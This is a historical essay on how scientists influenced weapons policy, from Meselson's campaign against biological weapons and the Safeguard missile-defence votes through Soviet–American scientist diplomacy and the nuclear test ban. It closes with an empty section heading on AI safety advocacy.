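Matthew Meselson was a Harvard biologist known for his experiments on how DNA copies itself. In 1963 Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who served on PSAC, the White House science committee, interested him in spending a summer at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agency asked him to study European nuclear defence. Meselson soon decided he could contribute little to that in one summer and switched to chemical and biological weapons, which no civilian agency had seriously reviewed. Primack and von Hippel (1974) report in *Matthew Meselson and the United States Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare* that the Pentagon and the CIA let him see much secret information. The Army gave him a tour of Fort Detrick, its main biological warfare research centre.

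He found that American policy had drifted from Roosevelt's 1943 promise never to use such weapons first. The Army dropped this rule from its field manual in 1956. Spending on chemical and biological weapons more than tripled under Kennedy, to $300 million a year by 1964. During the Cuban missile crisis, military officials seriously considered attacking Cuba with a supposedly non-lethal virus, which by one estimate would have killed more than 1% of the people exposed.

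Meselson had moral objections, but much of his case was about American interests. Unlike Bohr and Oppenheimer, who had asked their government to give up an advantage, he could argue that this weapon was a liability. Biological weapons are cheap, suited to attacking large populations and most effective in a surprise attack, so a small country or a terrorist group might want them. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and developing germ weapons would help others get a cheap means of mass killing. The weapons were also of little use on a battlefield, because infected soldiers would not fall ill for a day or more. Supporters of the programme replied that the country had to make the weapons to learn how to defend against them. Meselson answered that nobody could inoculate a population against every germ an enemy might choose, and that masks and protective suits would work without any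 weapons research.

His report had little effect. Meselson had hoped that the secret material would give the report authority, but he came to think that including it had mostly reduced the number of people who could read the report. For the next few years he kept consulting for the agency and attended Pugwash meetings, but avoided publicity because it might interest other countries in the weapons. By 1966 the United States was using herbicides and tear gas on a massive scale in Vietnam, and he decided that this was advertising the weapons anyway. He and the biochemist John Edsall started a petition for a top-level review. They approached politically moderate scientists first, expecting liberals to follow, and about 5,000 scientists had signed by the time the petition reached the White House in February 1967. President Johnson seems to have ignored it.

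The Army then unintentionally helped the campaign more than the petition had. In March 1968 nerve gas from a test in Utah drifted away and killed more than 6,000 sheep, and the Army took fourteen months to admit full responsibility. By February 1969 two television networks had broadcast documentaries on chemical and biological weapons.

### How much Meselson changed

Nixon had not been involved in the build-up and could reverse it without embarrassment. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had been Meselson's neighbour in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), Nixon asked Kissinger to look into the subject, and Kissinger ran into Meselson at an airport.

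On 30 April Meselson briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in a closed session. He argued in *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare* that American policy could have an important and possibly decisive effect on whether other countries took up these weapons. In June Nixon ordered the review that the petition had asked for. Kissinger's office gathered reports from the departments and PSAC and presented them to the National Security Council. Primack and von Hippel write that Meselson did not participate directly in the review, but Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan, who studied the decision much later, place him on PSAC's panel. He was certainly circulating papers on the issues at the time, and he and Doty organised a conference on them that summer.

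On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced all biological weapons and the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical ones. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its biological stockpile.

The Nixon Foundation says that the council "overwhelmingly agreed that biological weapons were unnecessary". If so, the scientists may have been arguing for something that officials already believed. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, Nixon ended the programme just when 25 years of effort had finally produced working weapons. But a country with thousands of nuclear warheads could do without them, and officials could see that without hearing it from Meselson, a Harvard professor who had been saying it since 1963. In the summer of 1969 the Senate Armed Services Committee also voted to remove all money for developing offensive chemical and biological weapons.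 Some cutback was therefore likely that year without Meselson, though perhaps not a complete renunciation.

The evidence for Meselson's influence is better on a smaller decision, where outsiders and insiders gave Nixon different advice. Nixon's announcement left it unclear whether the ban covered toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, such as botulinum. The council's staff gave him three options: keep toxins, keep them only if chemists could make them synthetically, or give them up. In February 1970 Nixon gave them up. By Primack and von Hippel's account, this went further than any government adviser, including PSAC, had recommended, and followed the advice of outside critics like Meselson. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits the decision to Meselson alone. That may be too generous, since keeping toxins would have muddied a policy Nixon had just announced.

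### The vote on Safeguard

Confidential advice had kept the United States from building a missile defence for almost ten years. Primack and von Hippel recount in *Advice and Dissent* (1974) that Eisenhower decided against it after consulting PSAC. Kennedy attacked that decision in the 1960 campaign and then, as president, accepted the same advice. In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara brought every past and present presidential science adviser and Pentagon research director to see Johnson. All except John Foster, the research director at the time, opposed a missile defence. But the Joint Chiefs and leading senators wanted one, and Nixon was threatening to make it an issue in the next election. Johnson approved Sentinel, a "light" system against Chinese missiles. When McNamara announced it, he cited the scientists' opposition to a heavier system against Soviet missiles but did not mention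 that all of them except Foster had opposed the light one too.

In March 1968 two of the advisers, Hans Bethe and the physicist Richard Garwin, published an article in *Scientific American* on how easily an attacker could defeat such a system. Garwin's *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"* describes the article as a public summary of their work on PSAC panels. Bethe said he had spent ten days on the telephone urging Pentagon officials to clear the talk it was based on. The Army was also looking at sites in pleasant suburbs, where residents objected loudly, according to Time's *The ABM*.

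In March 1969 Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which was basically the same system with its missiles moved away from the cities. Its main purpose was now to protect American missile silos, which arms controllers considered less dangerous than protecting cities. The debate increasingly focused on whether the equipment would work.

Senator Albert Gore's subcommittee heard Bethe, Killian and other former advisers speak against missile defence. The administration responded by naming experts of its own. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, told senators that he had consulted Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had led PSAC's panel on strategic weapons. Two days later Panofsky told them that he and Packard had met by accident at an airport and talked for about half an hour, and that he thought Safeguard unwise. The administration did not consult PSAC itself until three days after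 Nixon announced his decision. It asked members to keep their views confidential, but made an exception for Gordon MacDonald, who was willing to support a very limited deployment.

On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50-50 on an amendment to stop all spending on Safeguard. Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* notes that a tie was enough to defeat it, though Vice President Spiro Agnew added his vote anyway. A second amendment, which would have allowed research but not deployment, lost 49-51 the same day, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 55*.

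The administration went ahead with the first two sites and in 1970 asked for money for more. Foster told Gore's subcommittee that a panel he had convened, which included many opponents of Safeguard, had found that the equipment would "do the job". Two of its members, Marvin Goldberger and Sidney Drell, wrote to Gore that the panel had said no such thing. The panel's report, which the Pentagon released that July, said that a more cost-effective system could be devised to protect the silos. In August the Senate nevertheless voted 52-47 to keep $322.2 million for additional sites, according to Voteview.

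Two years later the ABM Treaty, which the Senate approved by 88 votes to 2, stopped Safeguard from growing any further. The U.S. Army's *SMDC History* quotes a Pentagon official who called Safeguard a "catalyst" for the arms agreements. If he was right, the United States would have lost a bargaining chip if the scientists had won in 1969. However, the close votes may have made Nixon more willing to trade away a system that Congress might soon stop funding.

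Nixon had much more at stake in missile defence than in biological weapons. He had taunted Johnson in 1967 for not building a missile defence, and the Joint Chiefs badly wanted one. The opponents of Safeguard had a White House committee and nearly every former science adviser on their side, which was more support than Meselson had from an old neighbour and a petition. Nixon listened to Meselson because he had little to lose by agreeing with him.

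### The end of PSAC

Guyford Stever, who ran the National Science Foundation, arrived late for PSAC's last meeting, in the autumn of 1972. The members had come to discuss how to improve their relations with the president. Stever recalls in *Tumult* (Stever 2002) that he met the physicist Luis Alvarez, who was on his way out and told him, "We've been fired." In January 1973 Nixon announced that he was also abolishing the science adviser's staff office and moving much of its work to the foundation. Congress had 60 days to object and did not.

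The usual explanation is that PSAC's past and present members had embarrassed Nixon in public over Safeguard and over the supersonic transport, a passenger aircraft that he wanted the government to help pay for. Garwin led a confidential review of the aircraft for Nixon in 1969 and later testified about its noise and technical setbacks. The administration refused to release the review until opponents of the aircraft sued.

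Stever calls it simplistic to blame missile defence alone for PSAC's abolition. Since Kennedy's time, the National Security Council's staff had taken over many of the defence questions on which PSAC had built its reputation. The scientists had moved on to subjects such as pollution and food, where they had fewer clear answers, and Johnson's White House had already begun to lose confidence in them during the Vietnam War. The timing partly supports Stever, since Nixon kept the committee for more than three years after the first Safeguard hearings. But the White House was also plainly hostile. When Stever said that the president still needed something like PSAC, Nixon's aides told him this was out of the question. Public dissent was probably the final reason for abolishing a committee that the president had largely stopped using.

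The members who had kept quiet about Safeguard, as the administration asked, lost their positions along with everyone else.

### Keeping access or speaking out

An adviser who disagrees with a decision has reasons to stay silent. Officials speak frankly only to people they trust not to repeat what they say in public. Few advisers will tell a powerful official something unwelcome, and one who leaves may be replaced by someone who never will. *The Advisor's Dilemma* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) gives these reasons, along with some others that the two physicists reject. One is that advisers owe the government the confidentiality that lawyers owe a client. They reply that a science adviser's client is the whole country. Another is that advisers need only keep the administration well informed, because the whole country elects the president, who has the final responsibility for policy. They call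 this absurd, because in a democracy the final responsibility lies with the citizens, and an adviser who knows more than other citizens has a greater duty to defend the public interest.

Their main argument for speaking out is that officials can easily ignore or distort confidential advice. In 1966 Jason, a group of academic scientists who did secret studies for the Pentagon, reported that bombing North Vietnam was ineffective. McNamara was apparently persuaded, but Johnson was not, and the bombing went on. The military partly adopted an electronic barrier that the scientists had suggested as an alternative. One leader of the study resigned from all his advisory posts and said he had been "a dupe."

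The Army received similar advice about its old nerve gas in private and in public, which allows a rare direct comparison of the two. Its own advisory committee had recommended destroying the gas in Colorado, where much of it was stored, but in 1969 the Army planned to send 27,000 tons of chemical weapons across the country by rail and sink them at sea. After a congressman publicised the plan, a National Academy of Sciences panel that included Meselson gave much the same advice as the committee, and the Army agreed within two days. Four years later, it still had not begun to destroy the gas.

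Advisers also tend to overestimate the influence they are saving for later, because future disputes look easier to win than the present one, whose difficulties they already know.

Primack and von Hippel conclude that, in every controversy they studied, scientists' public activity affected the outcome much more than confidential advice did. But they chose issues that had become national debates, so they left out disputes that an adviser settled quietly. Their history of missile defence includes two such cases, under Eisenhower and Kennedy.

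Whether an adviser should speak out depends on how much the committee's access is worth. Suppose that speaking out raises the chance of stopping a bad weapon by five percentage points, but also creates a one-in-ten chance that the president dissolves the committee. Speaking out is then justified only if the committee's remaining work is worth less than half as much as stopping the weapon. In 1958, when Eisenhower was relying on PSAC, this would have been a strong argument for silence. By 1969 Nixon was taking his technical advice on missile defence from the Pentagon, so PSAC had much less to lose. An adviser who speaks out usually makes that decision alone, even though it puts the whole committee at risk.

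Some scientists avoided the worst of the dilemma. Killian and York had already left the jobs they might have lost. Bethe and Garwin explained the physics without revealing secrets. Meselson criticised a policy that Nixon had inherited and had not yet defended. None of these options helps a serving adviser who has learned something alarming from a secret file. *Mr. President, What About...?*, in The Scientist, reports that past and present science advisers discussed the problem at a later meeting in Boston and could not agree on any of the major issues.

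### Soviet biologists and the secret programme

In April 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspection system. Meselson later wrote that the Soviet Union "even expanded its program after it was made illegal". According to New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted after the Cold War that the programme had continued throughout it.

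Some of the best Soviet biologists had encouraged the expansion. The most prominent, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, told military and party leaders in the early 1970s that the new methods of molecular biology could produce better weapons. Soviet genetics was still recovering from Stalin's support for Trofim Lysenko, who rejected the field, and weapons work brought money and equipment. The government set up Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation that secretly did much of the weapons research.

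The Soviet military had worked on biological weapons for decades and would probably have continued without Ovchinnikov, but he and his colleagues seem to have influenced how ambitious the programme became. Meselson's argument that a nuclear power had no need of germ weapons also applied to the Soviet Union, which had a huge nuclear arsenal, but Soviet leaders' own experts were telling them the opposite. American restraint did not have the decisive effect on Moscow that Meselson had hoped for in 1969.

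American scientists with access did not all favour restraint either. In a dissertation on microbiologists who advised the military, Vogel describes how some of them disciplined dissent within their profession. But American critics could go to the Senate or the newspapers, unlike Soviet biologists who objected to Biopreparat. Any Soviet biologist who knew enough to object was already involved in the secret programme.

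Evangelista's "paradox of state strength" therefore applies to weapons as much as to arms control. Ovchinnikov had the same kind of access to the Soviet leadership as Mikhail Millionshchikov, the physicist who had argued at home for limits on missile defence. Both were vice-presidents of the Soviet Academy of Sciences at some point.

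## Soviet reform, missile defence and nuclear testing, 1983 to 1999

Another vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, became a close adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took over the Soviet leadership in March 1985. Velikhov and his colleagues wanted their government to stop testing nuclear weapons, cut its arsenal and avoid copying the missile defence programme that Ronald Reagan had announced in 1983. By the end of 1991 it had done all three. The American physicists who worked with them had similar aims, but their president disagreed, and in 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty they most wanted.

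### How Velikhov reached Gorbachev

Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, funded research on shooting down missiles, much of it on space-based weapons. It looked to Soviet officials like preparation for a first strike, after which the United States would use its defences to stop the weakened Soviet retaliation. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had addressed this danger.

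Velikhov had worked on high-powered lasers, and Soviet leaders had already asked him to help review proposals for similar weapons of their own. After Reagan's speech he organised the Committee of Soviet Scientists, which wrote to the Federation of American Scientists to ask whether American physicists still opposed missile defence. His deputies included Roald Sagdeev, who ran the academy's Space Research Institute, and Andrei Kokoshin, a military analyst. Frank von Hippel, the Princeton physicist who chaired the federation, recalled thinking in Russian Peace and Democracy's *von Hippel, Frank and Sakharov, Andrei* that Kokoshin was there at first as a "minder" for politically naive scientists.

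The Americans first visited Moscow in November 1983. Richard Garwin, a veteran of the earlier missile defence debates, explained the weak points of the American designs to the Soviet scientists. Huge laser stations in orbit would be easy targets, and in space it is hard to tell a warhead from a light decoy.

In December 1984 the Communist Party's Central Committee invited Velikhov to go to Britain with Gorbachev, then one of the younger members of the leadership. Velikhov advised him closely from then on, but the Americans did not know this. In Kurokawa and von Hippel (2021), *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3*, von Hippel says that "we had never heard of Gorbachev" and could only hope that the Soviet scientists had influence. At the end of 1984, the talks had gone on for a year with no visible result. They became valuable because Velikhov, one of the people the Americans happened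 to be talking to, knew the next leader.

### Cheap countermeasures and the Soviet Star Wars

In 1984 Sagdeev and Kokoshin led a study that recommended an "asymmetric response", in which the Soviet Union would find cheap ways to defeat the American SDI instead of building its own. Soviet rockets could burn out faster, leaving less time to hit them, or spin so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. They could also carry decoys, and other weapons could attack the American satellites. Gorbachev later said that a tenth of the American investment would pay for a system to frustrate SDI.

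Von Hippel's account in Physics Today makes Soviet scientists' advice on missile defence look like a straightforward success. Velikhov and Sagdeev advised Gorbachev, who called missile defence "sheer fantasy" in a magazine interview in September 1985. Over the next two years, the government phased out most of the Soviet programmes he had inherited.

The archival evidence is less flattering. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Central Committee adviser on the defence industry, which show that the Soviet leadership approved a large matching programme on 15 July 1985. This was four months after Gorbachev took power and less than two months before that interview. One part of the programme covered missile defences on the ground and the other weapons in space. The leadership wanted the technology ready by 1995 but did not commit to deploying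 anything.

Velikhov had chaired an official commission on these weapons, which concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry still made its case, and Podvig thinks internal reports may have helped it by also recommending more research on lasers and similar weapons. The scientists lost the first big decision even though they had a sympathetic leader and were right on the technical question.

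The policy changed after October 1986, when Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik and failed to agree on deep cuts because of SDI. Two days later the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, asked for proposals to speed up work on countermeasures. The Soviet programme to match SDI began to look embarrassing. Its most advanced space project was Skif, a laser for attacking satellites, and a mock-up was due to fly in the spring of 1987. That February officials cancelled every experiment on board that might look like a weapons test. In May a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit, and by September all work on its successor had stopped.

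The Soviet government ended up with roughly the policy Sagdeev and Kokoshin had wanted in 1984. But the military had done its own studies of SDI, and some of the countermeasure projects were at least as old as the scientists' report, so the Soviet Union would probably have found a cheap way to counter SDI without the scientists. They may have made more difference by convincing Gorbachev early that SDI was not worth copying, so that he was ready to drop the matching Soviet programme once it got in the way of negotiations.

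Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, argues in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that the programme itself played some role in ending the Cold War. The usual version of this argument is that SDI forced concessions from the Soviet Union, which could not afford to compete. But most of the Soviet projects were older than SDI, and few of the new ones got past the planning stage. According to Podvig, Soviet officials did not seriously discuss moving money from the military to the civilian economy until about 1988, after they had made the main decisions about SDI. He concludes that SDI obstructed arms control and strengthened the Soviet hard-liners.

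### Separating arms cuts from SDI

The talks were stuck after Reykjavik, where Gorbachev had insisted on a single package, with no cuts in nuclear weapons unless Reagan accepted limits on missile defence. Reagan complained in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* that the package was aimed at "killing" SDI, his missile defence programme.

Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident, returned in December 1986 from seven years of internal exile. On 11 February 1987 von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, the director of the American federation, visited him at his Moscow flat. In *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, von Hippel (2017) recalls that Stone urged Sakharov to tell Gorbachev to ignore SDI and accept the arms cuts, and that Sakharov said he had been thinking the same. Three days later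 Sakharov argued at a scientists' forum in Moscow that SDI would never be militarily significant and that reductions should not wait for its end. Some Soviet strategists criticised him heavily. Von Hippel then presented Sakharov's recommendations in a speech to Gorbachev at the Kremlin.

On 26 February 1987 the Politburo agreed to negotiate separately on medium-range missiles. Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that December, and their countries went on to eliminate more than 2,600 missiles under it.

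The timing fits the view that the forum influenced the decision, and Gorbachev's own account is close to conclusive evidence. In a book published later that year, he wrote that the discussions at the forum had made a great impression on him, and that he and the Politburo had untied the package after discussing the forum's results. But he wrote the book partly for readers abroad and had good reason to flatter an international audience of scientists.

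He had also received different advice from his close adviser Alexander Yakovlev, who sent him a memorandum on 25 February. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty 1987-2019* (2019) calls it the single most powerful argument for untying the package. Yakovlev argued mainly from politics, especially Western public opinion, rather than from Soviet security or a link to SDI. Meanwhile, the US Congress was limiting SDI to research and development, partly because Garwin and other critics had made members sceptical of the programme. This made SDI look less threatening to Moscow.

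I think the scientists helped persuade Gorbachev that separate cuts were safe, and that Yakovlev persuaded him they were worth making. The decision would have been harder if either argument had been missing. But the scientists' argument had limits. According to Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, the foreign minister was ready to separate long-range weapons from SDI by December 1987, but Akhromeyev and another senior official held out.

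### Teller's access to Reagan

Edward Teller, who had fought the test ban under Eisenhower and Kennedy, was the nearest American equivalent to Velikhov. He had briefed Reagan on missile defence in 1967, when Reagan, then governor of California, visited the weapons laboratory at Livermore. Teller had also recommended his ally George Keyworth, who became Reagan's first science adviser. In September 1982 Teller met the president at the White House and asked for more support for an X-ray laser. This was a nuclear bomb that would explode in space and, in theory, send beams of X-rays at many missiles at once.

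Six months later Reagan announced SDI. A few White House aides had prepared the announcement in secret, and many senior defence officials learned of it only days beforehand. The decision was unusually closed for such a large public programme.

It is doubtful that Teller changed much. Reagan had disliked relying on retaliation for years, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had recommended more work on defences in February 1983. A huge public movement for a nuclear freeze had also given the White House a political reason to offer something more hopeful. Reagan would quite likely have launched a missile defence programme without Teller. The programme he did launch also differed from Teller's plan, because it focused mainly on non-nuclear weapons.

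Teller probably did more to make the technology look ready. In December 1983 he told Keyworth that the X-ray laser was about to enter its engineering phase. Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons design at Livermore, thought this badly overstated the results and drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director would not let him send it. Eisenhower had been able to weigh Teller's claims against advice from the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). Reagan had no comparable body, because Nixon had abolished PSAC and the new White House science council reported to Keyworth.

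Like Leo Szilard in 1939, Teller was asking a president to build a weapon. The physicists who opposed him were again asking for restraint, but they went to Congress instead of the president. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, told Reagan that Congress would cut SDI deeply if the administration reinterpreted the 1972 treaty to allow tests in space. Reagan's programme continued, but Teller's opponents kept it within the treaty.

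### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev's first arms control initiative was to stop Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and to invite the United States to join. Reagan's officials replied that the Soviet Union had just finished testing a new generation of warheads, while the United States still needed tests for its new missiles and for the X-ray laser. They also said nobody could verify a halt.

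Seismologists had a good answer to the last objection. A small explosion sends out relatively strong waves at high frequencies, where the waves from a distant earthquake are weak. On 14 September 1979 an array of instruments in Norway recorded a magnitude 5.8 earthquake near the Aleutian Islands. Between 1.2 and 3.2 cycles a second, only the earthquake was visible. Between 3.2 and 5.2 cycles, there was also a sharp spike from an explosion of about half a kiloton at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, some 4,000 kilometres away. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev this record in July 1986. (He described the explosion as chemical in 2013, but he and two colleagues have since called it a nuclear test.)

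Instruments close to the test site would work even better. In October 1985, at a Copenhagen conference for the centenary of Niels Bohr's birth, Velikhov proposed that private organisations pay for a laboratory to detect explosions. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We do not need anyone's permission to make it." This was optimistic, but it fitted the project's aim of honouring Bohr's idea of an open world.

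Von Hippel looked for Western partners, and three groups came to a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. One included a seismologist from the US Geological Survey, but Reagan was unlikely to let a government agency take part. The second, an international group of parliamentarians, would go ahead only if the United States also stopped testing. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation. Thomas Cochran, a physicist on its staff, proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov spent the weekend getting government approval and then signed.

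American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July. When Gorbachev had Velikhov brief the Politburo, many members disliked the idea of opening up without getting anything in return, and Gorbachev asked whether the project should continue. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he replied, "Sorry boss, they are already here!" The story is second-hand and comes from Velikhov himself, but it fits the dates. If the NRDC had taken six months to find its seismologists, the Politburo would have found it easier to refuse.

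The scientists set up three stations around the test site, first with instruments on the surface and later in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. They had no Soviet tests to record at first, because Gorbachev kept extending his halt on testing until February 1987. They measured background noise and set off chemical explosions to find out how well the rock carried seismic waves. This was useful because the same seismic magnitude could come from a much smaller explosion in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, a difference that had misled negotiators in 1960.

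The project's main result was political. After July 1986, with Americans running instruments near the main Soviet test site, it was much harder to argue that the Soviet Union would never accept monitoring on its own soil. Disputes over inspection had helped to prevent a full test ban under Kennedy. They also held up a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, which the two countries did not ratify until 1990. In those talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, the Soviet side insisted that distant seismic measurements were enough. The project's three stations could not prove, however, that a network would catch every very small or muffled test, and Moscow could have sent the Americans home at any time.

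Velikhov used the same method again in 1987, when he took American congressmen, journalists and experts to a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the Pentagon said could guide missile interceptors. The visitors concluded that it was an early-warning radar, but its location violated the 1972 treaty. The Soviet government admitted the violation two years later and began to tear the radar down. In 1989 he took another group to a laser site that the Pentagon had described as part of a Soviet SDI. Weapons experts who saw pictures of the equipment called it "toys". The site had a set of lasers with a total output of about 100 watts and one laser of 20 kilowatts, while the United States was then testing a laser of about a megawatt.

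The American negotiator Paul Nitze suggested that the Soviet Union accepted inspections because it expected to learn more from them than the Americans would. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, replies that this cannot explain the visits to the radar and the lasers, because Moscow asked for no inspections in return. He acknowledges that the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 probably influenced Gorbachev's decisions to extend the halt in testing and support the seismic project. Some gesture of openness was therefore likely that summer, but without the NRDC it probably would not have been the seismic project.

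Some demonstrations achieved much less. In July 1989 Soviet and American scientists showed that they could detect a nuclear warhead on a Soviet cruiser, in one case from a helicopter 70 metres away. The Soviet government wanted limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea, and American negotiators had said that nobody could tell them from conventional ones. The 1991 treaty on long-range weapons still left these missiles out, and the two governments only made a political promise to deploy no more than 880 each.

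### Strong states and open ones

Evangelista's paradox of state strength is that outside experts struggle to gain access to a centralised state, but such a state can carry out what its leader accepts. He bases this on these cases and on the Pugwash years. In an open state, a policy has to survive many separate decisions, and its opponents can lobby and testify too. An expert with an unpopular idea may therefore do best in a closed state with a receptive leader.

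The seismic project fits this pattern. In Moscow, approval took a weekend, and Gorbachev's support was enough to overcome a hostile Politburo. The American government had much less to do. It only had to grant export licences and visas and let the scientists put instruments on federal land, but a different office handled each request. Evangelista notes that exporting sensitive technology went rather smoothly, while routine visas ran into trouble. The Soviet seismologists did not reach Nevada until two years after the Americans reached Kazakhstan.

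Access to a powerful leader did not always let Soviet scientists shape policy. In July 1985 Gorbachev, who faced almost no formal checks on his power, approved a Soviet Star Wars programme that his scientific advisers thought pointless. Podvig thinks the political leadership could not resist the defence industry and was not confident of controlling it. Centralised power helped Velikhov with the seismometers, when he needed permission for a few dozen crates, but it helped him less against an industry that employed much of the Soviet scientific elite.

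The Soviet political system opened up after 1989, so the theory can be tested within the same country. Evangelista finds that supporters of disarmament became freer to promote their policies but less effective in getting them adopted. Their opponents were also freer, and military officers serving as elected deputies argued for continued testing, while Soviet missile defence specialists began to find allies among American supporters of SDI. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a master's thesis at American University, reports a similar decline in the 1990s. Networks of American and Russian scientists did much to define the first programmes of nuclear cooperation after the Soviet collapse, but their influence shrank as the Russian scientists lost resources and bureaucratic interests divided them.

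That second finding also points to a problem with the test of Evangelista's theory. The theory may be right, but much more changed than Russia's political structure. Russia became poor as it became open, and the Cold War ended, so its leaders had less money for scientists and less need of arms control advice.

There were also successes in the new conditions. In Kazakhstan a mass movement campaigned against testing at Semipalatinsk, and in 1990 the Soviet government said it would close the site. The last Soviet test took place elsewhere that October. Such public pressure would have been impossible ten years earlier. In October 1991 Thomas Neff, an MIT physicist, approached a Soviet deputy minister at a workshop in Washington and suggested diluting the uranium from old warheads and selling it as reactor fuel. Neff had no special access, but he was offering a bankrupt ministry a way to earn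 money. The resulting deal used up 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, and earned Russia roughly $17 billion.

### The test ban in Washington

In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union also held back. Christopher Paine, the congressional aide who devised the measure, recalls in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that even supporters of a test ban had given it no chance. Paine had attended the Moscow workshop in May, and the seismic project helped win the vote. The Senate did not pass a halt until 1992, when Congress attached one to a funding bill. The bill allowed at most 15 more tests before the end of September 1996, and George H. W. Bush, a month from an election, decided not to veto it.

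Bill Clinton's government could still have carried out more nuclear tests. In May 1993 the physicists Frank von Hippel, Sidney Drell and Ray Kidder spent two days discussing whether any were needed with the leaders of the Energy Department and its weapons laboratories. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, concluded that they were not, and the United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since September 1992.

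By 1995 Clinton was negotiating a worldwide ban on nuclear tests, and his officials disagreed about whether it should permit very small explosions. The Defense Department wanted to keep that option. Jason, the group of academic scientists that had studied the bombing of North Vietnam for the Pentagon, examined the question under Drell, with help from several experienced weapon designers. Its report, *Nuclear Testing* (1995), concluded that the United States could have high confidence in its existing weapons without testing them, as long as it kept inspecting them and replacing worn parts, and that tests below 500 tons would add little. On 11 August, about a week after Jason finished its summary, Clinton announced his support for a ban on explosions of any size.

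Clinton already wanted a treaty. Jason probably had more influence on its terms, because it gave him a technical reason, from people who had designed the weapons, to overrule the Pentagon on small tests. Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, as did Russia and China.

The treaty then needed 67 votes in the Senate, where the Republicans had held the majority since 1995. Its opponents argued that cheaters could hide very small tests and that American weapons might deteriorate. Jason had addressed the second point, but in October 1999 the directors of the weapons laboratories told senators that the programme for maintaining weapons without tests was promising but still unproven. Jason could be right and the directors honest, because Jason was describing the present stockpile and the directors were being asked to guarantee it for decades. On 13 October the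 Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with only four Republicans in favour.

The United States had therefore stopped testing but refused to commit to that by treaty. The 1992 halt needed only ordinary majorities and was part of a bill that the president wanted to sign, whereas 34 senators can block a treaty. How hard an open state is to move depends heavily on which procedure the experts' proposal has to get through. The physicists still got most of the practical benefit. Although the treaty is not in force, von Hippel and colleagues report that no country except North Korea is known to have broken it since 1998. They note that both Trump administrations have accused Russia and China of small tests, with no evidence offered for Russia and only ambiguous seismic evidence for China.

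### Checkel's alternative

In a 1993 article on Gorbachev's foreign policy, the political scientist Jeff Checkel explained the Soviet changes differently, giving more weight to policy windows and to "policy entrepreneurs", well-placed individuals who promote ideas to leaders when a window opens. His main example was a Moscow institute for the study of international relations, rather than the physicists. Yakovlev had directed the institute from 1983 to 1985 and brought its ideas into Gorbachev's circle when he joined it. On this account, experts can hold the right views for years and achieve nothing until a leader wants those views and someone he trusts puts them forward.

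The timing mostly supports Checkel. The Committee of Soviet Scientists had the same members and made much the same arguments in 1984, under Konstantin Chernenko, as in 1986, under Mikhail Gorbachev, but Soviet leaders listened to it only in 1986. In Washington, too, outside experts gained influence after a change of president, with no change in the structure of government. Evangelista credits Paine, Cochran and von Hippel with much of Clinton's reversal of policy on testing, and says that their influence grew as that of their Russian colleagues declined.

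Gorbachev was also often ahead of the experts. Von Hippel realised that Soviet reformers were using him to provide foreign support for proposals they already had. In October 1987, at Kokoshin's urging, he and three European specialists wrote to Gorbachev in favour of armies built for defence rather than attack. Gorbachev replied that this was close to his own thinking. In September 1988 a group of Americans suggested that he unilaterally withdraw 1,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, and that December he announced a cut of 5,000.

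Well-placed individuals need something to offer when a political opportunity arises. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* found that contacts made before the end of the Cold War were among the main reasons for the early success of nuclear cooperation in the 1990s. The seismic project depended on such contacts even more. Velikhov could get Gorbachev's approval in May 1986, but he needed Cochran's organisation to recruit American seismologists and ship their instruments to Kazakhstan, which it did within two months.

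## The AI safety community gains a hearing in Washington and London, 2015 to 2024

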